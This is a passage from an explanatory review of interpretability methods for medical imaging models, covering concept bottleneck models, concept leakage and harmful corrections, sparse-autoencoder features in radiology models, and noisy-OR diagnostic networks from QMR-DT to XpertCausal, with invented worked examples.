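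When the changes corrected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers saved the altered concept scores as a new training example. They then retrained the final layer on these examples. The second data set in the table, CheXpert 5×200, contains 1,000 chest X-rays covering five findings.

| Accuracy | Original model | Concept model before retraining | Concept model after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, first test set | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
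| Ultrasound, second test set (different population of cases) | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.753 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.537 | 0.570 | 0.590 |

For the chest X-rays, the original model is a pretrained network with a newly fitted linear output layer. The gains from retraining are between zero and two percentage points, reported without confidence intervals. On the second ultrasound set, 1.3 points is about eight cases out of 644. On the first ultrasound set, adding the concept layer lowered performance by four points, or six or seven cases out of 164, and retraining did not recover the loss.

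### Intervening on an added layer

Those six or seven cases point to a more basic problem. The experiment is a real intervention, but on a new model rather than the one the hospital was using. The hospital's original classifier goes from the image network straight to its own final layer. The concept scores are on a side branch that ends in a different final layer, so overwriting "ascites" changes the new model's diagnosis but cannot change the original's.

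Suppose someone adds a concept layer to the invented classifier that detects consolidation perfectly but has no entry for scanner labels, then trains a new final layer to imitate the original scores on the 100 X-rays. The best the new model can do is predict 0.70 for X-rays with a consolidation and 0.30 for those without. Changing the consolidation score from 1 to 0 then lowers the new model's output by 0.40, whereas removing the consolidation would lower the original classifier's score by 0.10. The intervention on the new model is correct, but it gives a confounded estimate of the effect in the original because the new model can't account for scanner labels separately.

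Good accuracy does not rule this out, nor does it show that the concept scores mean what their names suggest. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) analysed this type of model, which adds a concept layer to a frozen network. They found that layers of *random* "concepts" can achieve competitive accuracy, and proved that under certain conditions such a layer can reproduce the original network's predictions exactly.

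The proof is easy to follow on a small scale. Let a be the consolidation activation and b the label activation, and define two meaningless mixtures:

c<sub>1</sub> = a + 2b and c<sub>2</sub> = a − b

Call the first "pleural effusion" and the second "enlarged heart". A new final layer can compute

0.2 + 0.2c<sub>1</sub> − 0.1c<sub>2</sub> = 0.2 + 0.1a + 0.5b

which is the original score for every image. The accuracy is unchanged, and an auditor who raises "pleural effusion" by 1 sees the score rise by 0.20, although the classifier knows nothing about effusions. In general, the trick works when there are at least as many mixtures as independent directions in which the activations vary.

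Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two ways in which real concept layers still go wrong, even though they are not random. If researchers learn the concepts from a separate data set, the same finding may look different there. If an image-text model supplies the labels, its random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, but consistent ones remain, such as always assigning "sky" and "clouds" together. Their experiments used birds, everyday objects and synthetic images. Radiology seems more exposed to the second problem, since findings often occur together and a report describes a whole examination without linking each finding to an image. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between reports and single images. They also report that, on the chest X-rays, matching translated images to the names of the five findings gave an accuracy of 33.3%, when guessing would give about 20%. The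 model with the trained final layer reached 57%, so much of its accuracy must come from something other than this matching.

Training can make the added layer more orderly. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) use mediation analysis as a training objective. They penalise a model when swapping in an absent concept changes its output, or when the concepts' separate contributions do not add up to the total. They tested this on aircraft control, a racing game and bird photographs. They state that the effects they measure hold within the added network, and they make no claim about how the input affects the output. Explanations of medical classifiers should state the same limit. This limit doesn't matter if a hospital wants to replace its classifier with the concept model, but the hospital then needs to know how good the new model is.

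### Sparse-autoencoder features

To work within the original model, researchers need units that each represent one thing, and ordinary hidden units seldom do. Khosravi's *Beyond Explainability*, a radiologist's introduction to the subject, gives the example of a single unit that responds to both a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate such mixtures. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Researchers can set one feature to zero, rebuild the activations, and run the rest of the original model on them. This reverses the order of the image-text approach, since researchers find the features first and name them afterward.

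*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applied this to Mammo-CLIP, a model for mammograms, with 16,384 features. Passing the activations through the autoencoder reduced the AUROC by less than 2%. Keeping only the ten or so features most active for each class and zeroing the rest nearly restored the original AUROC in several cases, while zeroing more than about ten of the top features made it drop sharply. For suspicious calcifications, seven of the top ten features were active inside the area that radiologists had marked. Others responded to the background, and Nakka concludes that the model partly relies on irrelevant cues. That may be right, but the experiment zeroed the features as a group, so it didn't measure the effect of the background features individually. The clearest background feature was active whether or not there were calcifications, so it may not help the model tell the two cases apart.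 Zeroing that feature alone would test whether it does.

For models that write reports, the results are mixed. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, Microsoft's model for chest X-rays. A language model proposed a description of each feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted when the feature would be active. Only 288 of 16,384 features, or 1.8%, had clearly accurate descriptions. The researchers amplified some of the best-described features and compared the new reports with the old ones. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way and in no other. Amplifying a feature described as "immediate notification of findings by telephone" added a collapsed lung to one report. Evidently, a description can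 predict when a feature is active without reliably predicting what the feature does.

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) chose features by their effects on reports. In three report-writing models, they zeroed candidate features one at a time on 100 chest X-rays and had a language model count the clinical errors, such as false findings and wrong locations, that appeared or disappeared. They then suppressed the harmful features and doubled the helpful ones on 3,314 new X-rays. All three models' reports improved modestly. LLaVA-Rad's clinical accuracy score, for example, rose from 28.5 to 31.4. The helpful features were similar across the models, but the harmful ones differed, so auditing one model is little help in predicting the errors of another. The results are good evidence that the chosen features together affect the reports, but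 they don't link any of the features to a particular finding, and 100 X-rays are few for ranking hundreds of small effects.

Sometimes the influential feature has nothing to do with the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, collected 158 cases in which MedGemma 4B, Google's medical vision-language model, changed its yes-or-no answer about a chest X-ray when they reworded the question. One feature tracked the wording, so even a complete list of radiological findings would not have included it. Removing its contribution undid 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no" on average, and restored the original answer in 15% of cases. Holding the feature fixed in normal use cut these changes of answer by 31% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

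## Models that diagnose through named findings

A hospital that is willing to replace its classifier does not have to search for findings inside the old one. It can use a concept bottleneck model, which first scores the image for each finding on a fixed list and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

ŷ = f(g(x))

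where g turns the image x into a list of finding scores, ĉ, and f turns those scores into the diagnosis, ŷ. The first part is usually a large image network. The second can be as small as one linear equation.

Training requires images with a known diagnosis y and an expert's answer c for every finding. Let L<sub>Y</sub> measure the error in the diagnosis and L<sub>C</sub> the error in the findings. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

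- Independent training fits g to the experts' findings by minimising L<sub>C</sub>(g(x), c). Separately, it fits f by minimising L<sub>Y</sub>(f(c), y), so f learns from the experts' findings and never sees g's scores until the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's scores by minimising L<sub>Y</sub>(f(g(x)), y). This lets f allow for g's typical mistakes.
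- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise L<sub>Y</sub>(f(g(x)), y) + λL<sub>C</sub>(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much accurate findings matter compared with an accurate diagnosis.

The medical test used 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 and rated ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The root-mean-square error in the grade was 0.418 for sequential and joint training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for an ordinary network, so basing the grade on the findings did not reduce accuracy. Trained on a quarter of the data, the sequential model was about as accurate as the ordinary network trained on all of it.

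The researchers then simulated a reader who replaces the model's finding scores with the radiologists' ratings. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When the reader corrected all ten, independent training gave the best results because its f had learned from the radiologists' ratings.

Knee arthritis is an unusually favourable case because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so f only has to learn an existing grading rule. The simulated reader also never made a mistake.

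### An effect anyone can calculate

Suppose the last step of an invented model for chest X-rays is

pneumonia score = 0.2 + 0.6 × consolidation − 0.4 × enlarged heart

An X-ray with a consolidation score of 0.9 and an enlarged-heart score of 0.1 gets a pneumonia score of 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.9) − (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.70. An enlarged heart lowers the score because it suggests heart failure, which can also fill the lungs with fluid. If a doctor sets the consolidation score to 0, the pneumonia score falls to 0.16, so consolidation contributed 0.54. This calculation requires no image generator or masking value.

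This explanation is causal by construction because, unlike in the networks of Zech and colleagues, the image can affect the diagnosis only through the finding scores.

The causal claim is still only about the model. In an example from Koh and colleagues, correcting a model's score for a swollen knee can improve its prediction of arthritis, although making a patient's knee swell would not give them the disease.

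*Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) calculates such effects for lung nodules, small growths visible on CT scans. Its two models, built on different pretrained image networks, each predict the risk of cancer from eight findings and the nodule's size. Moving the lobulation score (how lobed the outline is) from its 10th to its 90th percentile, with everything else fixed, raised the average predicted risk by 0.04 in one model and 0.07 in the other. The same change in spiculation (spiky edges) raised it by 0.03 in both.

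There is little doubt that the finding scores affect the predicted risk, but it is much less clear what the scores measure. Raising the lobulation score raises the predicted risk, for example, but that score has little to do with lobulation. When the researchers compared the finding scores with radiologists' ratings of nodules held out from training, the lobulation scores explained only 5% and 15% of the variation, and the spiculation scores 8% and 17%.

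### Leakage

A finding score can also be right about the finding and still carry something else. Take a set of X-rays that all show a consolidation. In half of the patients the cause is pneumonia, and in the other half it is bleeding into the lung. A model gives consolidation a score of 0.8 whenever the patient has pneumonia and 0.6 otherwise. A clinician reads both as "consolidation present", which is correct every time. But the model's final step can be

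pneumonia score = 5 × consolidation − 3, limited to the range 0 to 1

which gives 1 for every patient with pneumonia and 0 for every patient with bleeding. The diagnosis is perfect, even though the presence of a consolidation cannot distinguish the two groups.

This is leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the diagnosis that isn't part of the concepts' meaning. The difference between scores of 0.8 and 0.6 must come from something in the image, possibly the portable scanner's label. The explanation would still be "pneumonia, because of the consolidation", so readers wouldn't learn about the shortcut.

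Joint training can reward this behaviour. A common error measure for a finding that is present is −ln(score), which is 0.22 for a score of 0.8 and 0.51 for 0.6. If every consolidation scored 1, this error would be zero, but f could not separate the groups. If λ is small, the improvement in diagnosis outweighs the extra error in the findings.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two measures of leakage:

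Concept-task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ<sub>i</sub>; y) − I(c<sub>i</sub>; y)] / H(y))

Inter-concept leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ<sub>i</sub>; ĉ<sub>j</sub>) − I(c<sub>i</sub>; c<sub>j</sub>)] / √(H(ĉ<sub>i</sub>)H(ĉ<sub>j</sub>)))

H(y) is the uncertainty about y, and the mutual information I(a; b) is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. The measures show how much more information a predicted score gives about the diagnosis, or about another score, than the true finding would. In the example, every patient has a consolidation, so knowing the true finding doesn't help predict the diagnosis, and I(c; y) = 0. The score fully determines the diagnosis, so I(ĉ; y) and H(y) are both 1 bit. The concept-task leakage is therefore 1, the maximum.

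Mammography results suggest that something similar happens in practice. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) trained standard concept bottleneck models on breast masses, with findings labelled for 0% to 20% of patients. The finding scores had an average AUROC of 0.585, not far above guessing, while the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.819, close to that of an ordinary network. The diagnosis must therefore have relied mostly on information in the scores that had little to do with the findings they were named after.

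### Correcting a score

In the invented example, a patient with bleeding has a consolidation score of 0.6 and a pneumonia score of 0. The clinician confirms that there is a consolidation by setting its score to 1. The final step now gives 5 − 3 = 2, which the limit reduces to 1. The clinician's change was accurate, but it overwrote the hidden information and turned a correct diagnosis into a false alarm.

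Correcting a model's finding scores can test its faithfulness. If the diagnosis depends on the findings, replacing wrong scores with the true values should generally improve it. In 2020, Koh and colleagues found that a joint model trained with λ = 0.01 failed this test. Its finding scores matched the true findings less well, and correcting them slightly increased the error in the knee grade.

However, a correction can make a diagnosis worse even without leakage. Suppose a patient has a consolidation and an enlarged heart but no pneumonia, and the model with the two-finding equation above misses both findings. Its errors happen to cancel out at a threshold of 0.50.

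| What the reader corrects | Consolidation | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Right |
| Consolidation only | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | False alarm |
| Both findings | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Right |

Correcting all the findings is therefore a better test for leakage than correcting one. Even then, a model may do worse because f learned from scores such as 0.6 and 0.8 and has rarely seen an exact 0 or 1. A failed correction is a good reason to investigate a model but does not show what went wrong.

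### The dispute over leakage

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether leakage should be removed. Moreau and colleagues try to remove it by adding a penalty based on concept-task leakage to joint training. They also replace the usual linear final layer with a more flexible one that learns a separate curve for each concept. In their tests on news articles with photographs, the penalty reduced concept-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. When the researchers corrected the concepts one after another, their method was the only one of four whose accuracy improved consistently, and one of the others became less accurate.

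These results are encouraging, but the reference concept values for the news articles came from software that compared the articles with the concepts' names. The measure also checks one score at a time, so it would miss a diagnosis that the model encodes in a combination of two scores. The model's final layer adds up the concepts' separate contributions and could not use information encoded this way, but the three-layer network that Koh's team used for knees could. On photographs of 15 bird species, accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary network of the same size.

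*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) bases its main argument on gaps like that one. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts must discard useful information. The paper demonstrates this with only 22 concepts on CUB, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. A model without deliberate leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model that passes 500 unnamed numbers to its final layer alongside the 22 concept scores identified 73.3%.

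Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed numbers contain everything the image reveals about the answer that the concepts leave out (sufficiency), and each concept's contribution stays in its own score (localisation). To encourage this, training penalises errors that remain after every concept is set to its true value. With this penalty, the hybrid model's predictions improved when a simulated reader corrected its concepts. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the other model's, and for a typical species the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs.

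The argument is persuasive about accuracy but much less so about explanation. Sharing the top five inputs does not show how much 500 smaller influences add up to, and the 26 extra points of accuracy probably came largely from the unnamed numbers. For the birds that account for this gain, the named concepts leave out an important part of the explanation. In a hospital, the unnamed numbers could include the scanner's label. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but correctly treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. Still, a doctor might choose a concept model precisely to avoid shortcuts.

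In October, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, proved that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. (Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the paper's authors.) For a set S of corrected concepts, they define

harm(S) = average error after correcting S − average error before any correction

and construct cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, yet the harm is as large as one likes. The conditions describe where the model stores information, but they don't restrict what its final layer does with it. A corrected score next to unchanged unnamed numbers may be a combination that the final layer has never seen. The June paper had already conceded part of this, saying that benign leakage alone cannot guarantee useful corrections.

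Verghese and colleagues also tested what happens when a reader corrects only some of the concepts, as a busy clinician would. They built 80 sets of 50 concepts from the bird photographs and tried 512 random orders of correction for each. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all the concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average error still rose above its starting level at some point. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error, reduced this to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Corrections tended to do more harm when the concepts left out more of what identifies a species.

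The 91.2% makes the problem sound worse than it is because it counts even tiny increases in error. The error is −ln of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The worst increases averaged 0.0054, which corresponds to a fall in that probability of about 0.5% (from 0.800 to 0.796, for example). But averaging over all the images can hide large increases for a few of them.

### Less harm, less help

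A model can also reduce harm by responding less to every correction. Suppose harmful corrections add 0.10 to a model's average error and helpful ones subtract 0.30. Halving the model's response to every correction might change these figures to 0.05 and 0.15. This lowers the harm, but it also cuts the net reduction in error from 0.20 to 0.10.

In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) checked for this by measuring harm and useful gain separately. Their medical data were breast ultrasound images from three sources. For one of the public sources, a breast radiologist and a breast sonographer independently described each image using six fields from BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary for features such as a lesion's shape and margin, and a senior reader settled their disagreements. The team then compared training that minimised the average error over the possible corrections of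 each image with training that minimised the error after the worst correction.

To isolate the response to corrections, they started both models from the same uncorrected diagnosis. Worst-case training reduced the harm in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven combinations of training data and three test sources. In every comparison it lost more useful gain than it removed harm. These are the results for models trained and tested on the same source:

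| Source | Harm removed | Useful gain lost | Net increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hospital images | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.0092 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.0188 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.0341 |

The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies. On a reserved set of 146 cases, the difference was in the same direction, but the confidence interval included zero. The results also don't show that worst-case training produces a worse model overall. The worst-case model's uncorrected diagnoses had a slightly higher AUROC on all three sources, and one of the BUS-BRA comparisons reversed when both models started from that model's diagnosis.

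A more basic limitation is that the models predicted the findings badly. On BUS-BRA, they were less accurate for every field than always guessing the most common answer. Models that recognise the findings better might respond differently to corrections.

Lai and colleagues also retested the October penalty on 80 new sets of bird concepts. It reduced the harm in all 80, as Verghese and colleagues had reported. But the error was also higher in all 80, by about 0.005, and nearly all of that increase was present before any corrections were made. Because harm is the change from the starting error, a model with a higher starting error can look safer. In a separate experiment with identical starting predictions, the penalty left only 8.5% of the harm from single corrections and 9.3% of the useful gain, so the reader's corrections had much less effect on the model's predictions.

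The increase of 0.005 is tiny, and weaker versions of the penalty removed some of the harm without raising the error after partial correction. Still, a model would score well on harm alone if its diagnosis never changed when readers corrected its findings. This also matters for explanation, because a diagnosis that barely changes when a finding is changed does not depend much on that finding.

### Guaranteeing which regions can matter

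Even a finding score without leakage does not show which part of the image it came from. *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, November 2026) describes a concept bottleneck model for lung nodules that provides a guarantee about this. The model divides a small CT image around the nodule into 64 patches and computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each. It multiplies each patch by its gate before mixing it with its neighbours, then uses the gates again as weights when it averages the patches into six finding scores. A patch with a gate of 0 is closed, and its content contributes nothing at either step. The malignancy score depends only on the six finding scores, so it can't depend on the content of closed patches either.

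The researchers tested this on 15 trained models, in which about two-thirds of the patches were closed. When they kept the gates fixed and filled the closed patches with air or extreme noise, the finding scores and the malignancy score did not change at all. When they removed the first multiplication, the scores changed substantially in all 15 models. The check was worth doing because Mamba, the type of network they used, has five routes by which a patch can reach the output. Blocking the route that researchers usually describe as Mamba's selection mechanism was neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a patch from reaching the output.

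The guarantee holds only while the gates stay fixed, and the gates depend on the image. In an earlier version of the model, replacing the closed patches with air and recomputing the gates reopened all of those patches and changed the finding scores. The guarantee therefore does not establish what the output would have been if a closed patch had looked different.

The guarantee also doesn't explain individual findings, because all six share the same set of closed patches. It cannot establish that "spiculation" came from the nodule's edge and "texture" from its interior. Each finding has its own second gate, which produces a separate map, but maps from a normal model and one trained on shuffled labels were nearly as similar as maps from two normal models. Parveen and Zia conclude that the maps mostly show where the nodule is, which the model had learned from outlines supplied for half of the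 training patients.

The guarantee also does not make corrections reliable. Replacing the predicted findings with radiologists' ratings, in random order, raised the average AUROC from about 0.84 to 0.893 after five findings, but the average fell to 0.890 after the sixth. AUROC rose steadily in only 7 of the 15 models. In one of the five test groups, the predicted findings worked better than the radiologists' ratings, and the researchers could not determine whether leakage or unusual ratings were responsible.

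### What the findings cost

The accuracy lost by going through findings varies a lot with the image network. Parveen and Zia trained three types of network on the same 764 nodules, with and without the bottleneck:

| Network | AUROC, ordinary classifier | AUROC, concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.908 | 0.845 |
| Vision transformer | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| Mamba, without gates | 0.869 | 0.843 |

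The gated model also scored 0.843, so the guarantee did not lower the score any further, although only the gated model was trained on the nodule outlines. The vision transformer's score barely dropped, but the best concept model still scored well below the best ordinary classifier.

Labelling the findings takes a lot of work because an expert has to answer every question on the list for every image. Ma and Gilhuijs reduced the work by giving the model the frequency of each finding in benign and malignant cases. They used these frequencies to guide the finding scores for unlabelled patients and to set the starting weights of the final layer. With labels for 10% of the patients, the average AUROC of the finding scores rose from 0.619 to 0.741 for breast masses, from 0.650 to 0.787 for breast calcifications and from 0.597 to 0.642 for lung nodules. The diagnoses remained close to those of an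 ordinary network.

The saving is smaller than the 10% figure implies, because the frequencies came from the findings of all the training patients, which a hospital starting without labels would not have. With rougher frequencies based on general radiology knowledge, the findings for the breast images were somewhat less accurate, but still much more accurate than with standard training. Image-text models that scored the findings from written descriptions, without any labels, had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing.

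Accurate labels are of little use if the list of findings leaves out what matters most. In the lung models of Tushar and colleagues, the eight findings plus the nodule's size reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the original screening data and 0.72 or 0.73 on data from another hospital. Including the findings made the prediction look more like a radiologist's reasoning but did not make it more accurate, since size alone scored 0.86 and 0.73.

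When Ma and Gilhuijs corrected the model's mistaken findings, the AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules, but by only 0.011 for breast masses and 0.034 for calcifications. One likely reason is that their list of findings for nodules included large size. Another is that the "malignant" labels for those nodules were radiologists' own ratings of suspicion, from the same database as their ratings of the findings. The corrected model may have been predicting the radiologists' opinions from their descriptions, which is easier than predicting cancer.

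## Models in which the disease causes the findings

A concept bottleneck model computes the diagnosis from the findings, but in the patient, the disease causes the findings.

The direction of the model affects the explanation. The invented bottleneck model subtracted 0.4 from the pneumonia score of every patient with an enlarged heart, even one with clear lungs. The subtraction was a proxy for heart failure, which was not in the equation. A model that runs from disease to findings can include heart failure. It then has to infer which diseases may have caused the findings on an X-ray.

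### From INTERNIST-1 to QMR-DT

The idea is much older than neural networks for X-rays. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program with profiles of more than 500 diseases. The profiles took 15 person-years to compile. Each finding in a profile has two ratings. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. Fever in alcoholic hepatitis has a frequency of 4 and an evoking strength of 0, because most of these patients have a fever but fever is too common to suggest any particular disease.

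INTERNIST-1 converted the ratings into points using a homemade scale and added them up. On 19 difficult published cases, it did about as well as the hospital's clinicians and worse than the experts who discussed the cases. Its developers did not consider it ready for clinical use, partly because it could not explain its reasoning.

*A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1990) turned the same knowledge base into a network of probabilities called QMR-DT. It has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows, all pointing from a disease to a finding. The researchers converted the frequencies into probabilities (a 4 became 0.80) and estimated how common each disease was from 192,000 hospital discharges. They no longer needed the evoking strengths, because the laws of probability let them calculate how strongly a finding points to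 a disease from the other numbers. On 23 teaching cases, QMR-DT ranked the correct diagnosis first 12 times, and QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, did so 11 times.

### The noisy-OR

Several diseases can cause the same finding, so the model needs a rule for combining them. QMR-DT uses the noisy-OR, in which each disease the patient has gets its own independent chance to produce the finding. The finding is absent only if they all fail:

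P(finding k | diseases) = 1 − (1 − λ<sub>k</sub>) × ∏<sub>j</sub> (1 − η<sub>jk</sub>)

The product is over the diseases j that the patient has, and η<sub>jk</sub> is the strength with which disease j causes finding k. The leak, λ<sub>k</sub>, is the chance that something not on the list produces the finding. Heckerman (1989), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, credits the leak to Max Henrion, one of the developers of QMR-DT. For a finding with ten possible causes, the rule needs ten strengths and a leak, whereas a full table would need a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of diseases.

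Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

P(diseases | findings) = P(findings | diseases) × P(diseases) / P(findings)

P(diseases) is the probability of a particular combination of diseases before anyone looks at the X-ray. P(findings) is the sum of the numerator over all combinations of diseases.

Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia and 10% have heart failure, independently. Pneumonia causes an opacity, a hazy or white area in the lung, with strength 0.7, and heart failure does so with strength 0.6. Only heart failure causes an enlarged heart, with strength 0.8. Each finding has a leak of 0.05. A patient with both diseases then has an opacity with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.886.

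| Diseases | Before the X-ray | Chance of an opacity | Chance of an enlarged heart | Before × opacity | Before × both findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.0360 | 0.0018 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.18 | 0.715 | 0.05 | 0.1287 | 0.0064 |
| Heart failure only | 0.08 | 0.620 | 0.81 | 0.0496 | 0.0402 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.886 | 0.81 | 0.0177 | 0.0144 |
| Sum | 1 | | | 0.2320 | 0.0628 |

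If the X-ray shows an opacity, the probability of pneumonia is (0.1287 + 0.0177) / 0.2320 = 0.63. If it also shows an enlarged heart, the probability is (0.0064 + 0.0144) / 0.0628 = 0.33. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| What the doctor has seen | Pneumonia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Opacity | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Opacity and enlarged heart | 0.33 | 0.87 |
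| Opacity and normal heart | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| No opacity | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| No opacity, but enlarged heart | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The enlarged heart nearly halves the probability of pneumonia, even though no arrow connects the two. It makes heart failure likely, and heart failure would account for the opacity without any pneumonia. Statisticians call this explaining away. When there is no opacity, the enlarged heart has no effect on the probability of pneumonia, but the bottleneck equation would still subtract 0.4 for it.

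This reasoning can fail when the model omits a cause of a finding. In one of the 23 teaching cases, a patient with thyroid cancer had a high level of the thyroid hormone T3, which the cancer does not cause. The patient's oral contraceptives would explain the high level, but QMR-DT had no arrow from the contraceptives to the hormone, and it ranked the cancer 57th.

### Which disease is responsible

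The 0.33 is the probability that the patient *has* pneumonia, which is different from the probability that pneumonia caused the opacity. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, argue that a diagnosis should use the second kind of probability. In their example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. The patient quite likely has emphysema, but it probably isn't causing these symptoms.

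Their solution is to ask a counterfactual question about how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if a doctor could cure this one disease. For the patient in the invented hospital with an opacity and an enlarged heart, curing pneumonia would clear the opacity only if pneumonia alone had produced it, which has probability 0.16 under the noisy-OR. The corresponding probability for heart failure is 0.63. In the remaining 0.20, curing either disease alone would leave the opacity, because both diseases had produced it or the leak had. Curing heart failure would also return the heart to normal size with probability 0.82, so the expected number of findings removed is 1.45 for heart failure and 0.16 for pneumonia.

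Richens and colleagues compared two ways of ranking diseases on 1,671 clinical vignettes, using the same disease model for both. Ranking by probability was 72.52% accurate and ranking by a counterfactual measure was 77.26% accurate, so the gain came entirely from the ranking method. The 44 doctors in the study averaged 71.40%.

The counterfactual numbers depend heavily on the noisy-OR, since data alone cannot determine them. Under the noisy-OR, a disease can also never make a finding less likely. This matters for X-rays because a large collection of fluid around the lung can hide an opacity behind it.

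### XpertCausal

QMR-DT relied on a person to enter the findings. In May 2026, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) attached a neural network that reads them from the image, in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*. Their model, XpertCausal, uses 40,083 pairs of X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR. It works as follows:

1. An image network, InceptionV3, gives a probability for each of 11 concepts, such as a mass, opacities or an enlarged heart.
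2. A noisy-OR model connects the concepts to five conditions: suspected malignancy, pneumonia, pleural effusion, heart failure and pneumothorax. A sixth label, "no relevant finding", stands for the absence of all five.
3. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label. Five conditions have only 32 combinations, so the software can check them all.
4. The explanation lists the concepts that most support the predicted label, ranked by log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a concept is with the disease than without it.

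A radiologist decided which arrows could exist by marking 10 of the 66 possible pairs of concept and label as strong, 11 as weak and the rest as unconnected. Training adjusted the strengths of the 21 permitted arrows but could not add new ones.

The researchers compared XpertCausal with three other models. Causal (Learned) has the same noisy-OR structure but allows all 66 arrows. XpertXAI, their earlier model, feeds the concepts into a decision tree. The third is an ordinary InceptionV3 network that predicts labels directly from the image. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the labels are correct.

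| Model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.008 |
| Causal (Learned) | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.025 |
| Ordinary network | 0.683 | 0.038 |

XpertCausal's explanations improve on XpertXAI's because they rank concepts by how much they contribute to the diagnosis. XpertXAI lists the two concepts with the highest probabilities, whether or not the decision tree used them. But XpertCausal's list contains only concepts that support the diagnosis. In the invented hospital, the enlarged heart cuts the odds of pneumonia by a factor of 3.5, and a doctor who wondered why the model had not reported pneumonia would not find that in a list of reasons for heart failure.

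Explaining away is also likely to be weak in this model, because the radiologist's matrix has no concept with strong arrows from two diseases. The arrows to opacities from malignancy, pneumonia and heart failure are all weak, and weak arrows had an average strength of 0.095 after training. If both opacity strengths in the invented hospital were that low, an enlarged heart would reduce the probability of pneumonia only from 0.39 to 0.31.

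### Where the improvement came from

The ordinary network's AUROC of 0.683 is suspiciously low. The same type of network, trained on the same X-rays, detected an enlarged heart with an AUROC of 0.865 and averaged 0.801 over the 11 concepts. A network that can learn those concepts should be able to learn diagnoses that depend on them, so the ordinary network was probably poorly trained, and beating it by 0.11 is weak evidence for causal structure.

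The comparison with XpertXAI has a different problem. XpertXAI's decision tree learned from concepts recorded as present or absent. Such a tree usually splits at 0.5, so it treats concept probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 the same. XpertCausal uses the probabilities themselves, which should improve both AUROC and calibration whether the arrows run from disease to findings or the reverse. A logistic regression on the same probabilities would have been a better control.

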